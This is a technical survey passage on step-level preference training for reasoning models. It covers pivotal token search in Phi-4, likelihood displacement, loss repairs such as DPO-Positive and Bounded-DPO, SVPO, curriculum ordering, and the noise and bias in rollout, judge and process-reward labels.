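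Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, show how this can go wrong. They took one GPT-4o solution to a competition problem and sampled 529 completions after each token to see how the chance of a correct answer changed. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, made success likely. A later token, "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12, put the solution at risk again. If this solution were the chosen answer in a DPO pair, the helpful token would get a push of 0.69 and the harmful one a push of 0.88.

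Tree search is one way to get pairs that differ in fewer places, and editing is another. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) have GPT-4 correct only the errors in the losing answer, with the winning answer as a guide, and use the corrected version as the chosen answer. Identical text after an edit doesn't cancel exactly, because each token's probability depends on everything before it. Jiang and colleagues therefore give the tokens that differ a larger weight, $1 + \min(1/\pi, \delta)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability and $\delta$ is a cap. If the cap is at least 2, a differing token with a probability of 0.5 counts three times as much as a shared one.

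### What a comparison at one branch can teach

With step-level pairs, the policy learns which continuation to prefer after a given prefix. *GPO* (2025) makes this precise using the advantage $A$ of a step, which is the expected result after the step minus the expected result before it. If the reference model proposes both steps and the advantage determines the preferences, the best policy under step-level DPO multiplies each step's original probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies a step's probability by 7.4 before rescaling, and an advantage of −0.2 multiplies it by 0.14.

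This result holds only if the labels reflect the size of the advantage, as they would if a rater sometimes picked the slightly worse of two close steps. If a search always labels the step with the higher Q value as chosen, plain DPO keeps raising that step's probability relative to the other's, however small the difference in Q value.

A comparison between steps also can't teach the policy to choose a different overall strategy. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* points out that if both steps belong to the same strategy, the loss contains no information about whether that strategy was good. The choice of strategy is part of the shared text, which cancels out of the loss. A search tree partly makes up for this at its root, where siblings can open with different strategies. But Xie and colleagues' recipe takes at most one pair from each level, so in a four-level tree only one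 of four pairs can compare openings. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes an even narrower method, Step-DPO, which trains only on the first incorrect step after a series of correct ones.

### Pivotal token search

Abdin and colleagues trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, on pairs that share a prefix and differ in a single token. To find the tokens that matter most, they used a procedure called pivotal token search, which needs a question with a checkable answer and one complete sampled response.

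1. Estimate the chance of success before and after a segment of the response, beginning with the whole response. Each estimate comes from sampling completions from that point and checking them against an answer key or, for code, a set of tests.
2. If the two estimates differ by less than a set threshold, discard the segment.
3. Otherwise split the segment and repeat the procedure on each part.
4. When a segment is down to one token and the difference still exceeds the threshold, keep that token as pivotal.

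An invented response of eight tokens shows the splitting, with a threshold of 0.2:

| Segment | Success before | Success after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–8 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Split |
| Tokens 1–4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | Discard |
| Tokens 5–8 | 0.41 | 0.85 | Split |
| Tokens 5–6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | Split |
| Token 5 | 0.41 | 0.43 | Discard |
| Token 6 | 0.43 | 0.82 | Keep |
| Tokens 7–8 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Discard |

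The search estimates the success rate at five points instead of nine, and the reduction is greater for longer responses. For a response of 1,024 tokens with one pivotal token, halving needs 12 estimates instead of 1,025. But the search can miss pivotal tokens. If one token raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and a later one lowers it to 0.5 again, the segment containing both shows no change and the search discards it. Abdin and colleagues note that the search finds every pivotal token if the success rate moves almost entirely in one direction.

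To form a pair, the program takes the text before the pivotal token as the prompt. The chosen continuation is a single token that raises the success rate, and the rejected one is a single token that lowers it. Both kinds must exist, because the success rate at a prefix is the average of the rates after each possible next token, weighted by probability. In the example, if token 6 had a probability of 0.3, the alternatives would have an average success rate of only 0.26. The developers found they could draw both tokens from the rollouts they had already sampled at that point.

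The Phi-4 Technical Report used only questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare in questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. At a success rate of 0.9, for instance, no token can raise the rate by 0.2.

Pivotal token search uses rollouts but isn't MCTS. It examines one finished response, without growing a tree, counting visits or using a selection rule to steer later rollouts towards promising branches. The pairs it produces still resemble siblings from a tree in which each step is one token.

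Many pivotal tokens are not mistakes. In one example, the model must clear fractions from an equation. Multiplying both sides by each denominator in turn is as valid as cross-multiplying, but this model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. The pair therefore trains the model to choose the method it uses more reliably, which may not be the better method for another model.

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes branching at the token where the model is least confident, which takes less compute because finding that token requires no rollouts. But low confidence doesn't reliably indicate that a token is important. In the GPT-4o solution, Abdin and colleagues marked the tokens with probabilities of 0.1 or less to show that these were distinct from the pivotal ones.

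### The Phi-4 ablation

Phi-4 went through two stages of DPO after ordinary fine-tuning. The first used about 250,000 pairs, almost all from pivotal token search:

| Type of data | Pairs |
|---|---|
| General multiple-choice questions | 132,859 |
| Mathematics | 76,552 |
| Python | 16,080 |
| C++, Go, Java, JavaScript and Rust | 21,806 |
| Safety and questions beyond the model's knowledge | 3,000 |

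The second stage used about 850,000 pairs of full-length answers generated by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4, with GPT-4o as the judge. To separate the effects of the stages, Abdin and colleagues tested the model after each one and also trained a version that skipped the first. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, MATH has competition problems, and DROP has questions about a passage of text. ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge open-ended answers.

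| Training | GPQA | MATH | ArenaHard | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 47.3 | 77.1 | 56.7 | 82.8 |
| Plus pivotal-token pairs | 53.6 | 80.5 | 66.5 | 86.1 |
| Plus judged pairs | 52.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 71.8 |
| Plus both | 56.1 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 |

On MATH, the pivotal-token pairs account for nearly all of the improvement. On GPQA, each stage helped alone, and the two together helped more. The judged pairs did better on ArenaHard, which is scored by a GPT-4 judge, but they lowered the model's DROP score by 11 points.

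The scores are from 2024, and much stronger models have since overtaken them, but the differences between the rows still show that single-token comparisons can improve whole answers. They don't isolate the effect of the shared prefix, because the two datasets also differ in size, in which models wrote the answers, and in whether an answer key or a judge supplied the labels. Kim and colleagues later ran a controlled test of shared prefixes, covered below.

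### When the chosen text becomes less likely too

As the 17 × 6 example showed, DPO can make both answers less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". Pairs from a tree seem especially prone to it because the two answers in each pair are so alike. Pal and colleagues (2024), in their paper on the Smaug models, had already identified small differences between the two texts as a cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log probability of both answers fell over a whole test set, and names similarity of meaning within the pairs as an important factor.

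Training on a preference pair can make the chosen answer less likely even when each answer is a single token. The model computes all its logits from one shared internal state, so changing that state changes the logits of other tokens too. If training could adjust each logit separately, it would raise the chosen token's logit and lower the rejected one's, and the chosen token would always become more likely.

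A toy model with three words makes this visible. Each word has a fixed position on a scale from negative to affirmative, and its logit changes by that position times the change in the internal state. The pair teaches the model to prefer "No" to "Never". Since "No" is the less negative of the two, raising the state by 1 increases its lead:

| Word | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
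|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | −1 | 0.600 | 0.128 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.200 | 0.016 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.200 | 0.856 |

With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313, as it should. The model now answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this fall was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

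For longer answers they derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes before predicting each token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. Ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. So training on two steps with nearly the same wording does not necessarily cause a large fall. CHES can't rank pivotal-token pairs, because each answer is a single token.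 Both sums in the score then consist of the same hidden state, so the score is always zero.

In a safety-training experiment, Razin and colleagues had models write two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained them with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70 percent of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, prevented the drop. For tree data, this favours pairing a step that leads to correct answers with one that leads to wrong answers, rather than pairing two good steps or two bad ones.

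### Repairs to the loss

Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty inside the DPO formula whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log g(y_w) - \log g(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -\log g(y_w))]\bigr)$$

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), their weight $\lambda$ ranged from 5 to 500. In the 17 × 6 example, two outcomes had the same loss of 0.288, although the right answer became more likely in the first and less likely in the second. With $\lambda = 5$, the first loss stays at 0.288, while the second rises to 2.46, well above the starting value.

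A simpler fix adds an ordinary fine-tuning term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which always pushes the chosen answer's probability up. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) object that this term soon dominates. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, its push on the chosen answer is at least ten times as strong as DPO's, and it doesn't weaken as the model learns the pair. They also argue that DPO-Positive keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling but does little to raise it.

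Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. Its loss replaces that answer's current probability with a mixture of its current and original probabilities. With an even mixture, eliminating the rejected answer can improve the ratio by at most a factor of two. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen answer then keeps at least half its original probability, provided the loss falls at every update.

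They compared the four losses by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset built from preference trees, and testing it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Loss | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 29.95 |

The ranking is tentative because it comes from one run per setting on a very small model. On instruction following with a 7-billion-parameter model, Bounded-DPO again came first with 74.28, while DPO-Positive scored slightly below plain DPO (72.46 against 72.73).

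Nobody seems to have compared these repairs on sibling pairs from MCTS. On such pairs, a fine-tuning term applied to the whole chosen answer also trains the model to imitate the shared opening, because the rejected answer has no matching term to cancel it. The penalty in DPO-Positive also responds to changes in the probability of the opening. Treating the shared text as part of the prompt avoids both effects.

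Researchers are still working on displacement. *ChainPrune* (2026) uses the way the two probabilities move together to explain why reasoning got worse in models trained to prefer shorter chains of thought. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tries to fix the problem by changing the measure of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model.

### Learning the size of the gap with SVPO

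*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* introduces a method, SVPO, that uses the Q values themselves as well as the labels, by training a value model beside the policy. The value model is a single extra layer on the language model, with an output between −1 and 1. It first learns to predict the Q value of each step, or the final reward for a finished answer. Training on pairs then minimises the sum of three terms:

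- the DPO loss for the two steps;
- a margin loss, $\max(0, \gamma - \Delta V)$, where $\Delta V$ is the value model's score for the chosen step minus its score for the rejected one, and $\gamma$ is the gap it should reach;
- a matching term, $(\beta h - \Delta V)^2$, where $h$ is again $\log g(y_w) - \log g(y_l)$.

The matching term trains the policy to separate the two steps according to their difference in value. If $\Delta V$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the target for $h$ is 6, so the ratio of the chosen step's probability to the rejected step's should grow by a factor of about 400.

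The researchers started from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and used 15,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH. For each question, they built trees until they had four correct solutions or ten trees. They also tested on two harder sets that supplied no training questions, Chinese university entrance problems (GaoKao2023) and university course problems (OCWCourses). All scores below are for answers written without search.

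| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 77.7 | 56.9 | 43.1 | 27.5 |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9 | 57.1 | 45.4 | 28.3 |
| SVPO without the matching term | 80.2 | 58.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 |
| SVPO | 81.7 | 59.5 | 47.1 | 34.2 |

The matching term adds 0.9 to 2.1 points, so the size of the gap provides useful information beyond the label. Even without the matching term, SVPO beats DPO on whole solutions, most clearly on the university problems.

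Neither the policy nor the value model can learn from sibling pairs which prefix is better. Another experiment shows the effect on the value model, which can also guide a search at answer time that keeps several partial solutions and extends the best ones. SVPO scored 67.2 on MATH when the search kept three partial solutions. The score fell to 56.7 when the researchers trained the value model only on comparisons, without absolute Q values. On GSM8K, this weaker value model did worse with three partial solutions than with one, 82.1 against 83.8. The researchers' explanation is that it could rank siblings but not steps that followed different prefixes.

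The policy's own probabilities ranked the steps in training pairs very accurately but did poorly on pairs from new questions, which suggests that the policy had partly memorised the comparisons. The value model was more stable.

*TPO* (2024) drops the pairs altogether and trains on the tree's branches as a ranked list, with rewards that vary by step.

### Choosing the order of the pairs with AlphaLLM-CPL

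The search's scores can also decide when the model sees each pair. This is the approach of AlphaLLM-CPL, the method in *Towards Self-Improvement of LLMs via MCTS*. It collects sibling pairs and pairs of complete answers whose values differ by more than a set margin. Before each pass through the data, it gives every pair a priority:

$$\text{priority} = r_{\text{gap}} + 0.5\, p_{\text{gap}}$$

The reward gap $r_{\text{gap}}$ is the difference between the total rewards that a reward model assigns to the two texts, and it stays fixed. The policy gap $p_{\text{gap}}$ is the log probability of the chosen text minus that of the rejected text under the current policy, so it changes as the model learns. The program scales both to between 0 and 1. It trains on high-priority pairs first, so training begins with clear differences that the policy already tends to order correctly and moves on to harder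 ones. To avoid training on many pairs from the same prompt in a row, the program takes the top pair from every prompt, then the second pair from every prompt, and so on.

The comparison covered three models, each first fine-tuned on the best answers from its own search:

| Training | LLaMA-2 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3 8B Instruct, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.6 | 38.5 | 28.2 |
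| Fine-tuning on the best answers | 26.5 | 46.7 | 31.0 |
| Pairs of complete answers | 29.7 | 52.3 | 31.6 |
| Best and worst step at each depth, as in Xie and colleagues | 31.7 | 53.9 | 31.4 |
| Both kinds, random order, first pass | 32.4 | 54.8 | 32.2 |
| Both kinds, random order, second pass | 32.1 | 53.6 | 31.7 |
| AlphaLLM-CPL, first pass | 34.3 | 55.8 | 32.6 |
| AlphaLLM-CPL, second pass | 36.5 | 57.3 | 33.1 |

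When the pairs were in random order, a second pass through them made all three models slightly worse. With the curriculum, all three kept improving and finished 0.9 to 4.1 points above the best result from random order. For Mistral, the reward gap alone worked better than the policy gap alone, and combining the two worked best.

Adding sibling pairs to the complete ones also helped, by 0.6 to 2.7 points in the first pass. In a separate experiment with Mistral, the researchers added 10,000, 30,000 and then 47,000 sibling pairs to 59,000 complete pairs. Accuracy rose and fluctuated less with each addition. Part of this improvement may come from having more data, since they didn't test adding the same number of complete pairs instead. They also saved the model every 200 training steps and reported the best version from each run, which inflates the scores of every method in the table, especially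 those whose accuracy fluctuates most.

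## Where do the scores in the tree come from, and how reliable are they?

The label on a preference pair is correct only if the search scored the two steps in the right order. The scores come from six main sources:

| Source | What it measures | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Whether the finished answer matches a key or passes tests | Accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| Rollouts | How often the policy gets from this step to a right answer | Small samples, and results that depend on the policy |
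| Self-evaluation | The policy's own probability that its reasoning is correct | Shares the policy's blind spots |
| Value model | A trained prediction of the chance of success | Errs on unfamiliar text |
| Process reward model | A trained prediction of whether a step is sound | Can reward style over logic |
| Judging model | Another model's opinion of a step or an answer | Has biases and misses errors in hard problems |

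Many systems combine several of these. AlphaLLM, for example, adds up a value estimate, a process score and an outcome score with fixed weights. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* recommends tree search mainly for mathematics and code, where a program can check the end of the answer reliably. (Tasks without such a check are covered below.)

### Right answers reached by wrong steps

A verifier is the hardest of these sources to exploit, but it checks only the final answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it.

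In mathematics, too, models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled solutions from one of the Qwen team's own mathematics models and checked by hand a random selection of those with correct final answers. A substantial share contained reasoning errors, and the share was larger for harder problems. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) documents more recent models using invalid arguments to reach correct answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

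In a search tree, a flawed step like this can become the chosen step in a preference pair, and DPO then makes the policy more likely to write it.

### Asking the policy to grade itself

Xie and colleagues add the policy's self-evaluation to the outcome score. When an answer key is available, a correct finished answer scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so self-evaluation can't put a wrong answer above a right one. Self-evaluation matters more before the search reaches an answer.

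They tested how well the policy could score its own solutions with and without the reference answer in the evaluation prompt. They report accuracy and AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than chance. ARC-C is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Evaluation prompt | GSM8K AUC | GSM8K accuracy | MATH AUC | MATH accuracy | ARC-C AUC | ARC-C accuracy |
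|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reference answer | 74.7 | 72.5 | 76.6 | 48.8 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Without reference answer | 62.0 | 69.5 | 48.1 | 42.3 | 55.8 | 48.4 |

On MATH, the model's self-evaluation scores were slightly worse than chance when it was not given the reference answer. With the reference answer, the AUC rose to 76.6, so much of the useful signal came from that answer. Accuracy was still below 50 percent despite the higher AUC, which suggests that the scores were in roughly the right order but badly calibrated. Poor calibration does less harm to a method that only compares sibling nodes.

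Giving the search access to ground-truth solutions raised the accuracy of the training signals from 81.2 to 97.9 percent and the trained model's score on MATH from 32.2 to 34.7. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so a current model might grade itself much better. But if a model makes a mistake because it learned something false, it will probably also grade that mistake as correct.

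### How noisy are rollouts?

A Q value based on rollouts is an average of a few random results. Suppose the policy would succeed 60 percent of the time from one step and 40 percent of the time from its sibling, and the search runs eight independent rollouts from each. The better step will get the higher score about 72 percent of the time, the two will tie about 14 percent of the time, and the worse step will score higher about 14 percent of the time.

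The calculation is easier with the worse step's failures than with its successes, because these failures also have a probability of 0.6. Add them to the better step's successes, and the total behaves like the number of heads in 16 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Fewer than eight heads means that the worse step has come out ahead, and exactly eight means a tie:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{16}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{16-k} \approx 0.142$$

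$$P(\text{tied}) = \binom{16}{8}\, 0.6^8\, 0.4^8 \approx 0.142$$

The same method gives the results for other cases:

| True success rates | Rollouts per step | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 8 | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 32 | 93% | 3% | 4% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 8 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 32 | 75% | 7% | 18% |

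If the search discards ties, about one pair in six has the wrong label with eight rollouts, and nearly one in three with a single rollout. Xie and colleagues ran five trials per step, so many of the Q values in their trees were based on one or two results.

The typical error of a success rate near 0.5 is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts, so halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The error is 0.18 with eight rollouts and about 0.02 with the 529 completions that Abdin and colleagues sampled after each token in their example.

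### Why the best and worst siblings look too far apart

Most recipes pair the siblings with the highest and lowest Q values, which exaggerates the gap between them. Suppose four siblings are equally good, with a true success rate of 0.5, and each gets eight rollouts. On average, the highest measured success rate will be 0.68 and the lowest 0.32, a gap of 0.36 when the true gap is zero. The average gap would be 0.20 with two siblings and 0.53 with ten. Requiring a measured gap of at least 0.1 hardly helps, because it would remove only about 1 percent of the four-sibling pairs.

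A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shows how much of a measured gap is likely to be real. Let $\hat{X}$ be a measured score, made up of a true value $X$ with mean $\mu$ and independent noise $Z$ with mean zero. If both have normal distributions, the expected true value is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X}] = \mu + (\hat{X} - \mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

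If the true success rates of siblings have a standard deviation of 0.1, their variance is 0.01. Eight rollouts add noise with a variance of about 0.031, so true differences account for a fraction of 0.24 of the variance in the measured rates. A measured gap of 0.5 between two siblings then corresponds to an expected true gap of 0.12. With 32 rollouts, the expected true gap would be 0.28.

Plain DPO ignores the size of the gap between two scores, so noise in the scores harms it only when it reverses their order. Methods that put the gap into the loss are also affected by errors in its size. SVPO reduces this problem by taking its gaps from a value model, which smooths out some of the noise because it learns from many steps.

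The selection rule in MCTS keeps returning to steps that score well, which tends to correct scores that started too high by luck. The search rarely revisits a good step that started with a low score by bad luck, so its score stays low. In a short search, the rejected step may simply have had bad luck early on.

### A good chance of success is not the same as a sound step

With enough rollouts the noise disappears, but the average converges to the success rate, from that step, of the policy that generated the rollouts. That rate doesn't show whether the step is valid.

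A step with an arithmetic slip can score higher than a valid step. Suppose the policy corrects the slip 90 percent of the time, reaches the right answer in 80 percent of those cases, and never reaches it otherwise. The step's success rate is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If a sibling step starts a valid but harder argument that the policy completes half the time, its success rate is only 0.5. The flawed step would still rank higher after a million rollouts from each, because more rollouts only estimate these rates more precisely.

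*Full-Step-DPO* makes the underlying assumption explicit by defining the true label of a step as the probability of reaching the correct answer from it. In *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, Li and Li (2024) justify this for an ideal policy that is much more likely to follow a correct state with a correct step than with a wrong one, and that reaches the right answer more often from a correct state than from a wrong one. They prove that Q values for such a policy rise with each further correct step and fall with each further wrong one, with a large drop at the first mistake. A real policy may not meet these conditions. The policy in the example breaks the second because it succeeds more often after the slip than after the valid step.

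The same ambiguity affects the names of trained scorers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues point out that a "process reward model" trained on rollout results is really a value model. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) acknowledges that the scores of its process reward model are estimates of the base policy's future reward.

Labels from rollouts are still outcome supervision, because rollouts are scored only by checking their final answers against the answer key. Rollouts from each step show where the chance of success changed. This can reveal which step ruined a solution, but not an error that leaves the final answer unchanged.

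Scoring a step by how often the current policy succeeds from it, rather than by whether the step is correct, is suitable for some purposes. In Go, a move that leads to more wins is by definition a better move. If the aim of training is more correct final answers, the current policy's success rate is the right quantity to improve, and a mistake that the policy usually corrects does little harm. But the distinction matters when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof or a medical explanation. It also matters when the policy changes during training, because a label that was right for the old policy may be wrong for the new one.

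### What happened when researchers checked the labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared three sources of step labels by training a process reward model on each. For the rollout labels, they ran eight completions from every step and marked the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. For the judge labels, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the steps of the same solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2023.

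They tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. They also used each model to pick the best of eight solutions, and measured how often the chosen answer was correct across seven benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Solutions | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best of eight |
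|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

On average, rollout labels were the worst of the three for finding errors, even though the human dataset was less than a third as large. They were the best on grade-school problems but far behind on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The order reversed when the task was to pick a solution with the right final answer, as one would expect if a model trained on rollout labels learns to predict success. But the differences were small, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than any of the three.

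The difference was largest on solutions that had the right answer but a flawed step. A model trained on Math-Shepherd, an older public dataset of rollout labels, found the flawed step in 3.8 percent of cases on average, while the same base model trained on human labels found it in 38.2 percent. Several public process reward models had also, in effect, become outcome reward models, since they gave their lowest score to the final step, where the answer appears, in more than 40 percent of the responses.

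Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, later compared rollout labels with human labels for the same steps. They generated the rollouts with seven Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters. The labels matched the human ones only 61 to 67 percent of the time, and larger models did not agree with people more often. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 63.1 percent, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.5. A stronger model is more likely to reach the right answer from a sound step, but it also recovers from more bad steps, which can cause them to be labeled as sound.

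In two of their examples, a reward model trained on rollout labels made errors in both directions. It gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treated 481 as a prime number, although 481 is 13 × 37, and only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3 to base 10.

These results concern labels for single steps, not sibling pairs. Many of the mismatches come from marking a step correct after only one success in eight attempts, whereas a pair depends only on which of two steps scored higher. None of these studies measured how often people would agree with the ordering of siblings.

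### Cleaning the labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues combined rollouts with a judge, keeping a solution only if both placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40 percent of the data. A model trained on this smaller set clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels and did about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. With a larger dataset, the method produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had an average F1 of 73.5. But the filter discards a lot of expensive data, and it can't remove errors that both sources make. It probably also removes many hard problems, because a judge and a weak policy are most likely to disagree on those.

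Xie, Xu and colleagues instead addressed self-correction by having a judging model read every successful rollout. If a later step explicitly corrected the step being scored, they counted the rollout as a failure for that step. This raised the labels' agreement with people to between 67 and 71 percent. Errors remained partly because the method can't correct the label of a sound step when the policy failed to complete the solution from it. They then trained a reward model on the labels, replaced any label that differed strongly from its prediction, and repeated the process. The average F1 rose from 30.4 with raw rollout labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second. Relabelling works only if the reward model is right more often than the labels it replaces. They tested the final reward model by using it to select among finished answers, and did not train a policy with it.

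Researchers disagree about how to label a step that only occasionally leads to a correct answer. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains directly on the measured success rate, so that a step with a rate near 0.5 has less influence than one with a rate near 0 or 1. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that, after filtering, yes-or-no labels beat success rates by a wide margin, and that the best rule was to call a step correct after a single success.

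The single-success rule and the success rate can both mislabel steps. If a bad step leads to the right answer 5 percent of the time, at least one of eight rollouts will succeed with a probability of 34 percent, so the single-success rule accepts many bad steps. A sound step in a hard problem may succeed only 20 percent of the time. The single-success rule accepts it with a probability of 83 percent, but training on its success rate would teach the model that the step is probably wrong. The success rate depends on both the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the step. Comparing sibling steps avoids part of this confusion because both steps belong to the same problem and follow the same prefix.

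### What happens when a search optimizes a learned scorer

Trained scorers take less compute to run than rollouts, but repetition doesn't average out their errors. More rollouts bring a noisy average closer to the true success rate, whereas a trained scorer makes the same error every time it scores the same text. A longer search therefore has more chances to find text that the scorer overrates.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in a controlled setting. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against the smaller models while tracking the original model's score, which they treated as the true score. The true score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising. They call this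 over-optimization.

For the simplest method, which samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest imitation score, the true score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the original policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it remained accurate up to $n = 60{,}000$. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a true score of 0.83, the best of 150 gives the peak of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives 0.66.

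Random noise like that in the previous formula can't explain the fall, because it only makes the true score rise more slowly than the measured one. The true score falls only if the scorer rates some text highly for the wrong reasons. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, a penalty for drifting from the original policy, which is the role of $\beta$ in DPO, worked no better than stopping early. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the effect depends on the amount of preference data.

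Selection at a single node is mild because MCTS chooses among only a few siblings, but the pressure builds up over a whole tree and over repeated rounds of search and training. DPO adds its own risk, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as measured by GPT-4's preferences, for DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

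### How accurate does the scorer have to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how a scorer's accuracy affects tree search. Their scorer had access to the correct answer but reversed its judgment at random with a probability they chose. They used it to guide a form of MCTS on database queries and grade-school mathematics, and compared the results with re-ranking, which samples complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the scorer was right 80 percent of the time or less, and did better only at about 90 percent.

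The requirement is so high partly because their scoring rule gave each step the highest score of any rollout through it. If five rollouts from a bad step all fail, and the scorer reverses each verdict with a probability of 0.2, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one failure will be scored as a success. At 0.1, the chance is 41 percent. Averaging the rollouts' scores, as most of the training recipes do, would make single errors less damaging.

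On one database benchmark, tree search with a perfect scorer still failed 25 questions that a method based on repeated corrections solved. In 12 of them, the search had picked the wrong branch from several with the same score, often because it had not yet found a correct answer and every score was still zero.

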